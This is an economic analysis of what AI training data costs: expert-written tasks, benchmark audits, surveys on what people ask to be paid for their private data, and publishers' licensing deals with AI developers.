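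Suppose an expert spends five hours writing a forecasting task for a replica of Excel, a second expert spends two hours attempting it without seeing the answer, and a reviewer spends an hour reading the model's attempts. At $50 an hour, those eight hours cost $400. If half the tasks pass, the labour costs $800 per accepted task. A $20,000 environment shared by 200 tasks adds $100 per task. If the vendor keeps a third of what the customer pays for labour, its margin is $400, and the total price is $1,300 per accepted task.

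The wage, the margin and the price of the environment come from published figures. The eight hours and the 50% acceptance rate are guesses, because vendors rarely publish either. Five hours for the author falls within the limits the retail specialist described to Phoenix, which ranged from three and a half to eight hours. The table shows how the price changes with the wage and the acceptance rate if everything else stays the same.

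| Hourly wage | 80% accepted | 50% accepted | 25% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $850 | $1,300 | $2,500 |
| $110 | $1,750 | $2,740 | $5,380 |
| $400 | $6,100 | $9,700 | $19,300 |

Halving the acceptance rate raises the price of an accepted task about as much as doubling the wage. An expert with a higher wage can therefore cost less per accepted task. For example, an accepted task costs $1,750 from an expert who earns $110 an hour and gets 80% of their tasks accepted, but $2,500 from one who earns $50 an hour and gets 25% accepted.

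The table assumes that a rejected task takes as many hours as an accepted one, but a good vendor will drop weak ideas early. If reviewers reject bad tasks after two hours of work and accept 25% of all tasks, each accepted task takes 14 hours in total instead of 32. At $50 an hour, the price per accepted task falls from $2,500 to $1,150.

If the request, the model answer and the rubric total 2,000 words, the formula gives a price of about $490,000 per million tokens for the $1,300 task, almost the same as the rough figure for Cyc's rules. But a price per token understates the value of tasks, because the model also learns from its own attempts, which may be many times longer than the task.

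### What the experts earn

On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with typical pay between $35 and $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists offers well above that median, with $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

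An advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work the expert will get. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) makes this point about the attorney listings and reports that pay at Mercor averaged $110 an hour in October. That average is probably a better guide to what experienced professionals cost than the $400 maximum.

Pay also varies widely between companies. For jobs in law, medicine and finance that are open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so the two companies may want very different people. But in the typical kind of work, the best-paying company still offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. Nobody has published acceptance rates by company, so it isn't clear whether higher wages improve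 the tasks enough to justify the extra cost.

At Mercor's average wage, and with the same margin, a price of $2,000 covers about 12 hours of work, including time lost on rejected tasks. At $200, it covers 1.2 hours, which isn't enough for an expert to write a difficult task, a second expert to attempt it and a reviewer to check the scoring. The cheapest tasks must be much simpler, written by lower-paid people, or sold to more than one customer.

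### Environments and exclusive deals

Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a website replica often costs about $20,000. The companies that sell these replicas hire overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. More faithful copies of complex products cost far more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a replica of a product like the messaging program Slack.

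The more tasks share an environment, the less it adds to the price of each. Barber and Denain say that one replica of an office program might support hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 environment shared by 200 tasks adds $1,500 to the price of each, which is more than the labour and margin in the example above. If 1,000 tasks share it, it adds $300. A coding environment often contains only one task, but setting up a copy of a software project at a particular point in its history costs relatively little.

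According to Kourabi and Patel, developers buy a replica once and reuse it for later models, so its cost per task falls as they add tasks. But tasks stop being useful for training once models master them, and developers then have to pay experts to write more. Labour should therefore make up a growing share of the total cost over several generations of models.

The price also depends on who else can buy the same task. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a shared one. The exclusive buyer probably has to make up for the sales the vendor gives up. If an exclusive task costs $1,300, a lab would pay $260 to $325 for a shared one, and the vendor would need four or five customers to earn as much. A task that sells for $200 may well have cost several times that to make. The interviewees' range of $200 to $2,000 doesn't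 separate the two kinds of deal, so it is a poor guide to production costs.

Labs have other ways to lower the price. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and gives them exclusive contracts. They think it wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. They also report that OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, which would avoid vendors' margins. In the example, that would save at most $400 of the $1,300, and OpenAI would have to pay its own managers out of the saving.

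### What Mercor's accounts add

Mercor's finances provide a check on the margin. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites company documents that put gross revenue (what customers paid, before Mercor paid its contractors) at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build general-purpose AI models, so the accounts mostly reflect what AI labs pay.

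About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The summary puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, at 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The one-third margin in the example is based on the second-quarter figure.

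Two-thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or $2.3 million a day. The Star reported more than $4 million a day, which would imply revenue of about $2.2 billion a year at the same share. This is consistent with *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026), which reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so it can be far above what a fast-growing company has actually earned. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October, and puts the contractors' share at 60% to 70%. These figures agree well, but most probably originate with Mercor, so they aren't independent checks.

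Like Mercor, Handshake, a vendor that began as a job site for graduates, is growing quickly. Another report by The Information puts its annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January.

Mercor's accounts aren't enough to confirm the price of a task, because the company doesn't publish how many it sells and also earns money from other work, such as grading models' answers. If customers had spent the whole $614 million on tasks at $1,300 each, they would have received about 470,000. The actual number must be lower unless the average price was below $1,300.

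The margin may rise above a third. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 46%, the $800 of labour in the example would sell for about $1,480 instead of $1,200, with no change in wages. But Mercor bases the forecast partly on a change in its mix of business, so AI labs might not pay the whole increase.

### Why checking limits output

Experts don't seem to be scarce overall, and if they were, vendors could raise wages to attract more. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, counts more than five million experts in the company's network. Sacra puts the number working in a given week at a little over 30,000. Mercor therefore has far more people in its network than it uses, although membership is weak evidence of skill or free time, and some narrow specialities may still be hard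 to fill.

Barber and Denain's interviewees found checking tasks harder than recruiting. Checking is difficult to expand because somebody else has to understand and test the drafts each additional author produces. Paying authors more doesn't help if the vendor can't tell good work from bad. A mistake in a task also wastes the computing power used to train on it, which costs about $2,400 by one estimate that Barber and Denain cite. That is more than most tasks cost to make.

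SWE-bench, a public benchmark, shows how much careful reviewers can miss. Its tasks come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in open-source software. The model receives the original bug report and has to repair the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks in 2024 to remove faulty ones. Three engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

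The engineers did 5,097 reviews in total, or about ten for each task kept. The bug reports and tests were free, but if each review took an hour and the engineers earned the $60 hourly median in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), the checking would have cost about $610 per task kept.

OpenAI later examined 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team verified any problem they found. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or instructions that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

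In 49 of them, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so many correct repairs would have failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three. The remaining seven had various other faults.

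OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, and faulty tasks are more likely to be in that group, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. But the difficult group may be more relevant to someone buying training tasks, since labs want tasks that current models usually fail.

Checking becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose 10% of a vendor's drafts are broken, meaning no model can pass them. If a model passes half of the sound drafts, 18% of the drafts it fails are broken. If it passes 90% of the sound drafts, 53% of the drafts it fails are broken. The share of drafts that are usable, meaning sound but hard enough that the model fails them, falls from 45% to 9%. If each draft takes eight hours of work at $50 an hour, the price of a usable task rises from about $1,430 to $6,770. Task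 writers would presumably respond with harder tasks, but those would take longer to write and check.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, the best models' pass rate on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 of them, or 34% of the benchmark, to be broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

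Some of these faults are simple once found. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two. The audit also found tests that let incomplete repairs pass. An audit of tasks that a model fails, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, could easily miss such tests. In training, they may do more harm than an impossible task because they reward unfinished work.

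An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, examined the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it includes the lenient tests, which don't prevent a model from passing. The two audits therefore broadly agree, though both rely heavily on judgement about what a competent programmer could infer from an unclear request.

AI may make checking cheaper. The agents found 200 broken tasks where the engineers found 249, and OpenAI says models can now detect faults that used to be too expensive to look for at scale. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on its employees' salaries, although he doesn't say how much of this is for checking contractors' work. If agents take over more of the reviewing, part of the cost of a task will move from wages to computing, but somebody will still have to settle disagreements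 between the agents and the engineers.

### Could cheaper tasks do the same job?

Software developers' past work contains many possible tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe the project SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program, and automated checks verified whether the tests failed before the repair and passed afterwards. Only 21,336 tasks, or 4.7%, remained.

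If people had written the candidates, at $50 an hour and eight hours each, an acceptance rate that low would have brought the cost of each accepted task to more than $12,000. But the code changes already existed, and software did most of the filtering. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to the same article. At $1,300 each, that many expert-written tasks would have cost about $32 million.

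The two audited benchmarks were built from the same kind of material, so their faults suggest what a developer loses by choosing the cheaper method. Programmers wrote the original tests to check their own repairs and had no reason to allow for every other solution. The automated checks confirm that one known repair passes, but not that a different correct repair would. Most professions also have nothing like GitHub, with its millions of finished jobs and accompanying tests.

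OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically to test models. It has already had experts write GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. According to Kourabi and Patel, GDPval has more than 1,000 tasks across 44 occupations, written with experts who averaged 14 years of experience. OpenAI calls the approach "resource-intensive" but gives no cost. If expert labour cost $110 an hour, each attempted task took eight hours, and half the attempts were accepted, the labour for 1,000 accepted tasks would cost about $1.8 million. That may be too low, since many of the tasks take an expert several hours just to complete, and experts also have to grade the models' answers.

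## What people ask to be paid for private data

Wages are a poor guide to the price of old private messages, so researchers have to ask the owners their price or watch what they choose. In two such experiments, people asked for anywhere from 25 cents to more than $10,000 for an archive of their own social media data.

### Selling privacy and paying for it

The counterpart of willingness to accept (WTA), the seller's lowest price, is willingness to pay (WTP), the most that someone would pay to obtain or keep their privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, define both with a function u(w, p), which measures how well off a person is with wealth w and privacy p. If p₁ is more privacy and p₀ is less, then:

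u(w + WTA, p₀) = u(w, p₁)

u(w − WTP, p₁) = u(w, p₀)

The first equation describes someone who has privacy and sells it, and the second describes someone who lacks privacy and buys it. Standard economic theory predicts that the two amounts will be almost equal, because gaining or losing a few dollars barely changes a person's wealth.

Asking people for the lowest price they would accept encourages them to overstate it, as sellers do when they expect to haggle. Many experiments therefore use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure, published in 1964. The seller states a minimum price, and a computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the seller hands over the data and receives the full offer. If it is lower, there is no sale.

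Suppose the least Ana would accept for her messages is $50. The table shows what she gains or loses, compared with keeping them, if she states her true price, a lower one or a higher one.

| Random offer | She states $30 | She states $50 | She states $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Sells, loses $10 | Keeps the data | Keeps the data |
| $60 | Sells, gains $10 | Sells, gains $10 | Keeps the data, misses $10 |
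| $90 | Sells, gains $40 | Sells, gains $40 | Sells, gains $40 |

If Ana states $80, she never gets a better offer and sometimes loses a good sale, and if she states $30, she sometimes sells for too little. Stating her true price does at least as well as either, whatever the computer draws. The same logic applies to buyers. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised AI assistants, participants bid for a weekly subscription and paid the provider's cost if their bid was high enough. The instructions explained that a bid could not change that cost, so the best bid was the most they were willing to pay.

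The procedure removes the reason to bluff, but it works only if people know what their data is worth to them, understand the rules, and believe that a sale might happen.

### Why the starting point matters

At a shopping mall in the Pittsburgh area, Acquisti and colleagues tested the prediction that willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) are nearly equal. They offered 349 women a gift card for taking a short survey, and 92.3% came back to collect it. The card was either worth $10 and anonymous, or worth $12 but let the researchers link the shopper's name to her purchases.

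Some shoppers received the anonymous $10 card and could swap it for the tracked $12 one, in effect selling their purchase data for $2. Of these, 52.1% kept the anonymous card. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, in effect paying $2 for privacy, and only 9.7% did so. Both groups chose between the same two cards. Confusion does not explain the difference, since 95.7% of a control group chose an anonymous $12 card over a tracked $10 one.

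Acquisti and colleagues estimate from these results that WTA was about 5.5 times WTP, compared with an average of 2.9 times for ordinary private goods. They assume that everyone who chose the anonymous card valued privacy at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing, which gives averages of $1.04 among the sellers and $0.19 among the buyers. But if the women who chose the extra money valued privacy at $1 instead of nothing, the averages would be $1.52 and $1.10, and the ratio would be only 1.4. If some of those who refused $2 would also have refused $20, the ratio would be far higher than 5.5. The experiment is good evidence that the starting point matters, but it doesn't show how much it matters.

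Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, found a wider gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but wanted $80 a month, 16 times as much, to give access to it. Some high answers may be protests rather than real prices. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor whom Acquisti and colleagues quote, suggests that sellers name high values to signal that "their dignity is not for sale".

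For AI developers, the relevant price depends on whether they have to buy users' permission. If a chatbot company trains on conversations unless users object, its users are like the shoppers who received the tracked card, and few may go to any trouble to protect their privacy. If the company has to buy permission, it must pay users' willingness to accept (WTA), which is probably several times what they would pay to protect the same data.

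### Two prices for a social media archive

In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) used the BDM procedure to buy complete Facebook archives, including photos and private messages. Their main sample was 4,149 people, representative of American internet users, who had passed a test of the rules. The median asking price was $750, but prices clustered below $250 and at $10,000 or more. A quarter of participants asked for $10,000 or more, which the researchers interpret as a refusal to sell.

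The researchers then told half the participants that Facebook expected to earn about $400 per North American user over three years, and the other half that some users had each received $400 in a legal settlement. Among people who had asked for less than $400, 53% changed their price, almost always upwards. The prices of people who had asked for more hardly changed. If the $400 had worked only as an anchor, a number that pulls every answer towards it, the high prices should have come down too.

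Under the BDM procedure, the data's value to someone else shouldn't affect the lowest price a seller would accept. The revisions suggest that many people had no settled price or wanted what they saw as a fair share. Either way, sellers may ask for more as they hear what AI companies earn from data.

The sales were real, but the procedure selected only 18 people to upload their archives, and 14 did. With so small a chance of a sale, participants may not have thought hard about their answers. Still, the median is close to an earlier estimate. It comes to about $6 a month when spread over the typical user's time on Facebook. Collis and colleagues compare this with Prince and Wallsten's *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?* (2020), a hypothetical survey in which the average American wanted $5 a month to let Facebook share information from their Messenger texts.

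Prices also varied between groups. The median was $1,000 for men and $558 for women, and $1,000 for White participants and $500 for Black participants. A developer who offered everyone a low price would therefore get a skewed sample as well as a small one.

Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, report far lower prices for archives from X, formerly Twitter. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 Americans recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website. In the first, 67% of participants were willing to sell their archive, and in the second, 62% were. More than 64% named a price within the range the researchers had suggested, which was $0.25 to $2 overall.

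The researchers asked for a price only from people who had already agreed to sell for $0.25, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of X users would sell for $2. If it refers only to the people who had agreed, about 43% of all participants in the first experiment named a price in the range.

The suggested prices may also have anchored people's asking prices. Alizadeh and Gilardi found no significant difference in asking prices between people who saw a range of $0.25 to $1 and people who saw $1 to $1.75. But the standard errors in their price analysis for the first experiment are in the hundreds, presumably because a few people asked for huge sums, so the analysis couldn't have detected a shift of 75 cents.

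In the marketplace version, a sale also required at least 25 buyers willing to pay the seller's price, so someone who asked for $1 could expect at least $25 in total. Each buyer's price is low because many buyers share the cost, and a developer who wanted exclusive access to the archive would probably have to pay much more.

Much of the gap between $750 and $2 is probably due to the kind of data, since a Facebook archive contains private messages and most posts on X are public. The samples also differ. People on Prolific regularly sell their time and opinions for small sums, and these participants received $1.10 for the survey. Nobody had to hand over an archive, but the researchers told participants this only at the end, after they had named their prices.

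### What resale does to the price

A person who sells data to a marketplace or a broker may not know who will use it. Wu's *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* tested whether resale makes people more reluctant to share. The 1,188 participants, most of them students, took a personality test and then decided whether to release the results, with their names attached, to another person in the study. They could accept or reject each of five prices, from $0.01 to $2.99.

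When the instructions didn't mention resale, 21% of participants refused every price. When participants were told that the recipient could profit by selling the data to a third party, about 40% refused, and those still willing to sell wanted $0.39 more on average. The refusal rate was 29% when the data would be released to 30 people without resale. Participants seem to have objected more to somebody else making money from their data than to more people seeing it.

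Each participant made four decisions under different conditions, so part of the effect may come from comparing them. When Wu looked only at first decisions, the mention of resale still reduced participation but had no detectable effect on prices. The experiment also can't show what the people who refused would have accepted. Some might have sold for $6.99, and others might have refused any sum.

### Conversations with AI assistants

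Few of these experiments asked about AI training. One that did, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants, also recruited through Prolific. Each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could decline both. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on the conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

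Because these features varied at random, Zou could compare the effect of each one with the effect of price. A promise not to train on conversations raised the chance that someone would choose a plan by 3.1 percentage points, while each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point. The promise was therefore worth $2.97 a month, and keeping human reviewers out was worth $11.20.

Users valued avoiding training at $4.35 a month and avoiding human review at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks, compared with $2.42 and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive. A developer might want to use conversations for both purposes, for example by having contractors grade them before training on them. In Zou's model the two values add, so the average user values avoiding both at $14.17 a month.

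Participants chose between hypothetical plans and didn't have to pay for them. In the same survey, more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes this mostly to ignorance, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and those who knew used more privacy tools. But people who care about privacy may also be more likely to look up the policy, so teaching everyone the policy might change behavior less than the survey suggests.

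*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between concern and behaviour among 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. On average, the users were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month.

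That doesn't mean email costs more than $200 a month, because a subscription is worth much less than its list price to someone who would never have bought it, and the average can be negative even if many people would have agreed. Tran and colleagues also asked participants to rate hypothetical uses of their conversations. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details made a use more acceptable, but its purpose, such as training AI models, had no detectable effect. But in Alizadeh and Gilardi's second experiment, a tool that removed sensitive data did not make people more willing to sell. People may give a safeguard little weight when deciding whether to sell, even if they rate it favourably.

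### What people do when money is at stake

Evidence from real purchases suggests that many people give up some privacy for very little money. *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy* (Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, 2010) reports an experiment that offered participants a DVD from two online stores, one of which asked for more sensitive personal data. Almost all buyers chose that store when it was one euro cheaper. When the prices were the same, buyers used both stores equally often, so many apparently either didn't want the extra privacy even for free or hadn't noticed the difference.

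Light Blue Touchpaper's *Privacy economics* describes another field experiment, in which about one in three web shoppers paid an extra half a euro for privacy. Acquisti and colleagues cite work that may explain the difference. In that work, shoppers paid a moderate premium for privacy only when information about it was prominent.

These experiments measured what buyers would pay to protect a few personal details. Someone who tells a shop their date of birth to save a euro might still refuse to sell ten years of email for a similar sum, so the results are weak evidence about the price of a training corpus.

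Uncertainty about the consequences may also raise the price. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) let 610 people use an AI shopping assistant that might leak their data to a pricing algorithm, which would make them a worse offer. A comparison group faced a random surcharge of the same size. When participants knew that the risk was 30%, about half of each group used the assistant. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, fewer people used it when they risked a leak than when they risked a surcharge. People who sell private text for AI training similarly can't know how likely a model is to reveal it, so a developer who could credibly state the risk might be able to pay less.

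### From a price per person to a price per token

Dividing each payment by the amount of text it covers allows these valuations to be compared with other data prices. For a payment of V dollars covering T tokens, the price per million tokens is 1,000,000 × V/T.

Zou didn't measure how much people type. If a typical user types 20,000 tokens a month, or about 500 words a day, their text would cost about $150 per million tokens at $2.97 a month. This count excludes the model's replies, which the developer can already generate. If human reviewers also read the text, the price would be about $710 per million tokens.

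Zou measured what people would pay to prevent training (WTP), but a developer who buys permission has to pay what people would accept to allow it (WTA). The next table therefore multiplies the $2.97 by the two ratios of WTA to WTP and varies the amount of text. The results are rough because neither ratio comes from a study of AI conversations.

| Tokens typed per month | WTP only | WTA 5.5 times WTP | WTA 16 times WTP |
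|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $1,500 | $8,200 | $24,000 |
| 20,000 | $150 | $820 | $2,400 |
| 200,000 | $15 | $82 | $240 |

The amount of text matters more than the ratio. A developer who offers every user the same monthly payment gets the cheapest text from the heaviest users, unless those users want more money. They may well want more if they reveal more, but Zou reports only averages, so we can't tell from the survey.

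The other valuations need similar guesses. The table below uses 60,000 tokens for an X archive (2,000 posts of 30 tokens each), 500,000 tokens for a Facebook archive (about 85 words a day for 12 years), and 100,000 tokens a month for the personal data in Winegar and Sunstein's survey.

| Valuation | Payment | Assumed tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and Gilardi, one of many buyers | $1 | 60,000 | $17 |
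| Alizadeh and Gilardi, 25 buyers together | $25 | 60,000 | $420 |
| Winegar and Sunstein, median WTA | $80 a month | 100,000 a month | $800 |
| Collis and colleagues, median | $750 | 500,000 | $1,500 |
| Collis and colleagues, top quarter | $10,000 or more | 500,000 | $20,000 or more |

All but the last of these prices are below $1,600 per million tokens, the cost of new text at the lowest wage considered earlier, and at most a hundredth of the $150,000 for professional writing. Private text therefore looks cheap when people are willing to sell it, though these prices exclude the cost of collecting and cleaning it. Much of the text may also be useless. If only 10% to 40% of what people type is usable, as with web text, the $150 price would rise to between $375 and $1,500 per million usable tokens.

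The price also depends on how many people the developer needs. In the Facebook experiment, an offer of just under $400 would have attracted about 39% of participants, and $750 would have attracted half. Attracting three-quarters would have required offering everyone about $10,000. At 500,000 tokens per archive, the price per million tokens rises from $800 to $1,500 and then to $20,000. A developer who needs a large amount of ordinary private text can buy from only the cheaper sellers, but one who needs the records of everyone with a rare disease must also pay the people who ask for the most.

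A price per token works badly for short, sensitive records. Lin (2020), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separates a taste for privacy for its own sake from the fear of losing money when a company learns something. The taste alone was worth between nothing and $5 for each demographic fact. If such a fact is one token long, $5 for it equals $5 million per million tokens. People care about what a text reveals, so a page of harmless chat may cost less than a single diagnosis.

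### Work documents and professional knowledge

These experiments asked consumers about their own data. They didn't price company email, contracts, case files or engineering notes, which may be more useful for training a model to do professional work. The right to sell such documents usually belongs to the employer rather than the employee who wrote them, and is subject to the employer's duties to clients. The employer's WTA would depend on the risk of being sued, losing customers and helping competitors. The BDM procedure is poorly suited to such a sale, because a company is unlikely to let a randomly drawn price determine whether it hands over its files.

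Some of this material may already be in the conversations that Zou's participants valued. Between 80% and 84% of users in finance, professional services, information and healthcare said they used AI assistants for work. When an accountant pastes a client's figures into a chatbot, the $2.97 reflects what the accountant would pay to keep the conversation out of training, but not what the client or the firm would pay.

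The experiments also didn't measure what professionals would want to be paid for their know-how. The wages data companies pay show what experts accept for an hour's work, but many experts may not have considered whether the model they help train could reduce their future income. An expert who expects to lose work to the model might demand more, or might accept the offer, assuming somebody else would do the job anyway. Researchers could test this by offering experts different rates for the same task and telling only some of them that the model will compete for their clients.

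## What buyers pay for existing text and private records

Unlike experiments on what people would accept for their data, completed sales show what buyers paid. Most contracts are secret, but *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) compiles AI data deals from 2020 to 2025 using company filings, announcements and press reports. Kazlauskas has a commercial interest in this market because Kazlauskas runs Vana, a company that pays people who add their personal data to shared pools.

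### How sellers charge

Some sellers charge by the unit. In 2024, HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 a title and split the money equally with the authors. Independent musicians have licensed tracks for €0.30 to €2 each. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, per-unit pricing suits goods that are easy to count, when a publisher or platform can negotiate for many creators at once.

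The biggest text deals are licences for a whole collection. The buyer pays a fixed fee for access over a set period, and the seller keeps the rights and can usually license the same text to others. In 2024, Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year on these terms, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years. Part of OpenAI's payment is credit for using its models, which presumably costs OpenAI less than its face value.

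A company can also get data in exchange for a service, by offering a chatbot free or cheaply under terms of use that let it train on what people type. Nobody quotes a price for the data, so these exchanges normally don't appear in market figures. In other deals, buyers pay to have data labelled or new material made, and they are mostly buying labour of the kind that Mercor sells.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count only 7 of 24 major deals that paid the people who created the data. They list nine of the others as leaving creators unpaid, and the remaining eight include three unclear cases, the takeover of a software company and a free web archive. They say that individuals have too little bargaining power, and too little data each, for a lab to deal with them directly. At the newspaper *Le Monde*, though, the journalists' union won them a quarter of the AI revenue.

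When writers have no say in a sale, the price depends on what the archive's owner will accept, which might be much less than the writers would have asked for.

### Prices per million tokens

These sources report payments for text but not the number of tokens, so the table uses guesses of 100,000 tokens for a book, 10 billion for News Corp's archive (10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each) and 500 billion for Reddit (10 billion posts and comments of 50 tokens each). It also assumes that Google's deal lasted three years, since the business site Quartz reports that Reddit's data contracts ran for two to three years.

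The first row comes from Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (April 2024), in which the chief executive of the data broker Defined.ai put the market rate for text at $0.001 a word. Because this price is per word, we don't have to guess the volume of text sold.

| Deal | Payment | Tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate quoted by Defined.ai (2024) | $0.001 a word | – | $750 |
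| Reddit and Google (2024) | $60 million a year for three years (term assumed) | 500 billion (assumed) | $360 |
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | $250 million over five years | 10 billion (assumed) | $25,000 |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 a title | 100,000 a title (assumed) | $50,000 |
| News Corp and Meta (March 2026) | Up to $50 million a year for three years | 10 billion (assumed) | Up to $15,000 |
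| Associated Press and Anthropic (November 2026) | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Condé Nast and Meta (November 2026) | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Legal cost, not a sale:* Anthropic's book settlement (2025) | About $3,000 a work | 100,000 a work (assumed) | $30,000 |

The volume guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If News Corp's archive holds 3 million articles, OpenAI is paying about $83,000 per million tokens, and if it holds 30 million, about $8,300. Reddit's text would still be cheaper than News Corp's even if both guesses were off by that much. Books vary less in length, so the HarperCollins figure is more reliable.

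Every price in the table is well below the $150,000 per million tokens estimated earlier for new professional writing, because the owners have already paid for the text. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, describes the magazine publisher's licensing business he once ran as close to pure profit.

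News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta together bring in up to $25 million a quarter. That is about 1% of the $2.28 billion in quarterly revenue the company reported in November 2026. But if nearly all of the licensing money is profit, it equals about 12% of that quarter's $215 million net income, before tax on that money.

### What the newest deals cover

These prices are probably higher than what developers pay for training data alone, because many licences also let an AI assistant look up current articles when it answers a question. Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, cites a report that the deal lets Meta retrieve News Corp's new stories for users as well as train on its archives. Kelly says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that training is now the main purpose of only 40% to 50% of deals.

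News Corp's deals don't show that text is becoming more expensive. Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $50 million a year, the same amount OpenAI has paid on average since 2024. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the OpenAI deal as exclusive and say exclusivity raised its price. But News Corp has since sold training rights to Meta too, so any exclusivity must have been limited or must have ended.

The prices of most of the latest deals are not public. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the magazine publisher's former chief executive told staff about the agreement at an internal meeting. People Inc., another magazine publisher with a Meta deal, calls its contract "all-you-can-eat". It said Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to its $52.7 million of licensing and other revenue in the third quarter, so Meta's share must be less than the total.

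Just before the American midterm elections, Anthropic licensed polling data for election night from the Associated Press. This was its first paid licence with a news publisher, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Media executives had said in August that Anthropic believed its use of publishers' content was covered by fair use, an American doctrine that allows limited use of copyrighted work without permission. A company that believes this has little reason to pay for old articles, but it can't get live polling data from an archive.

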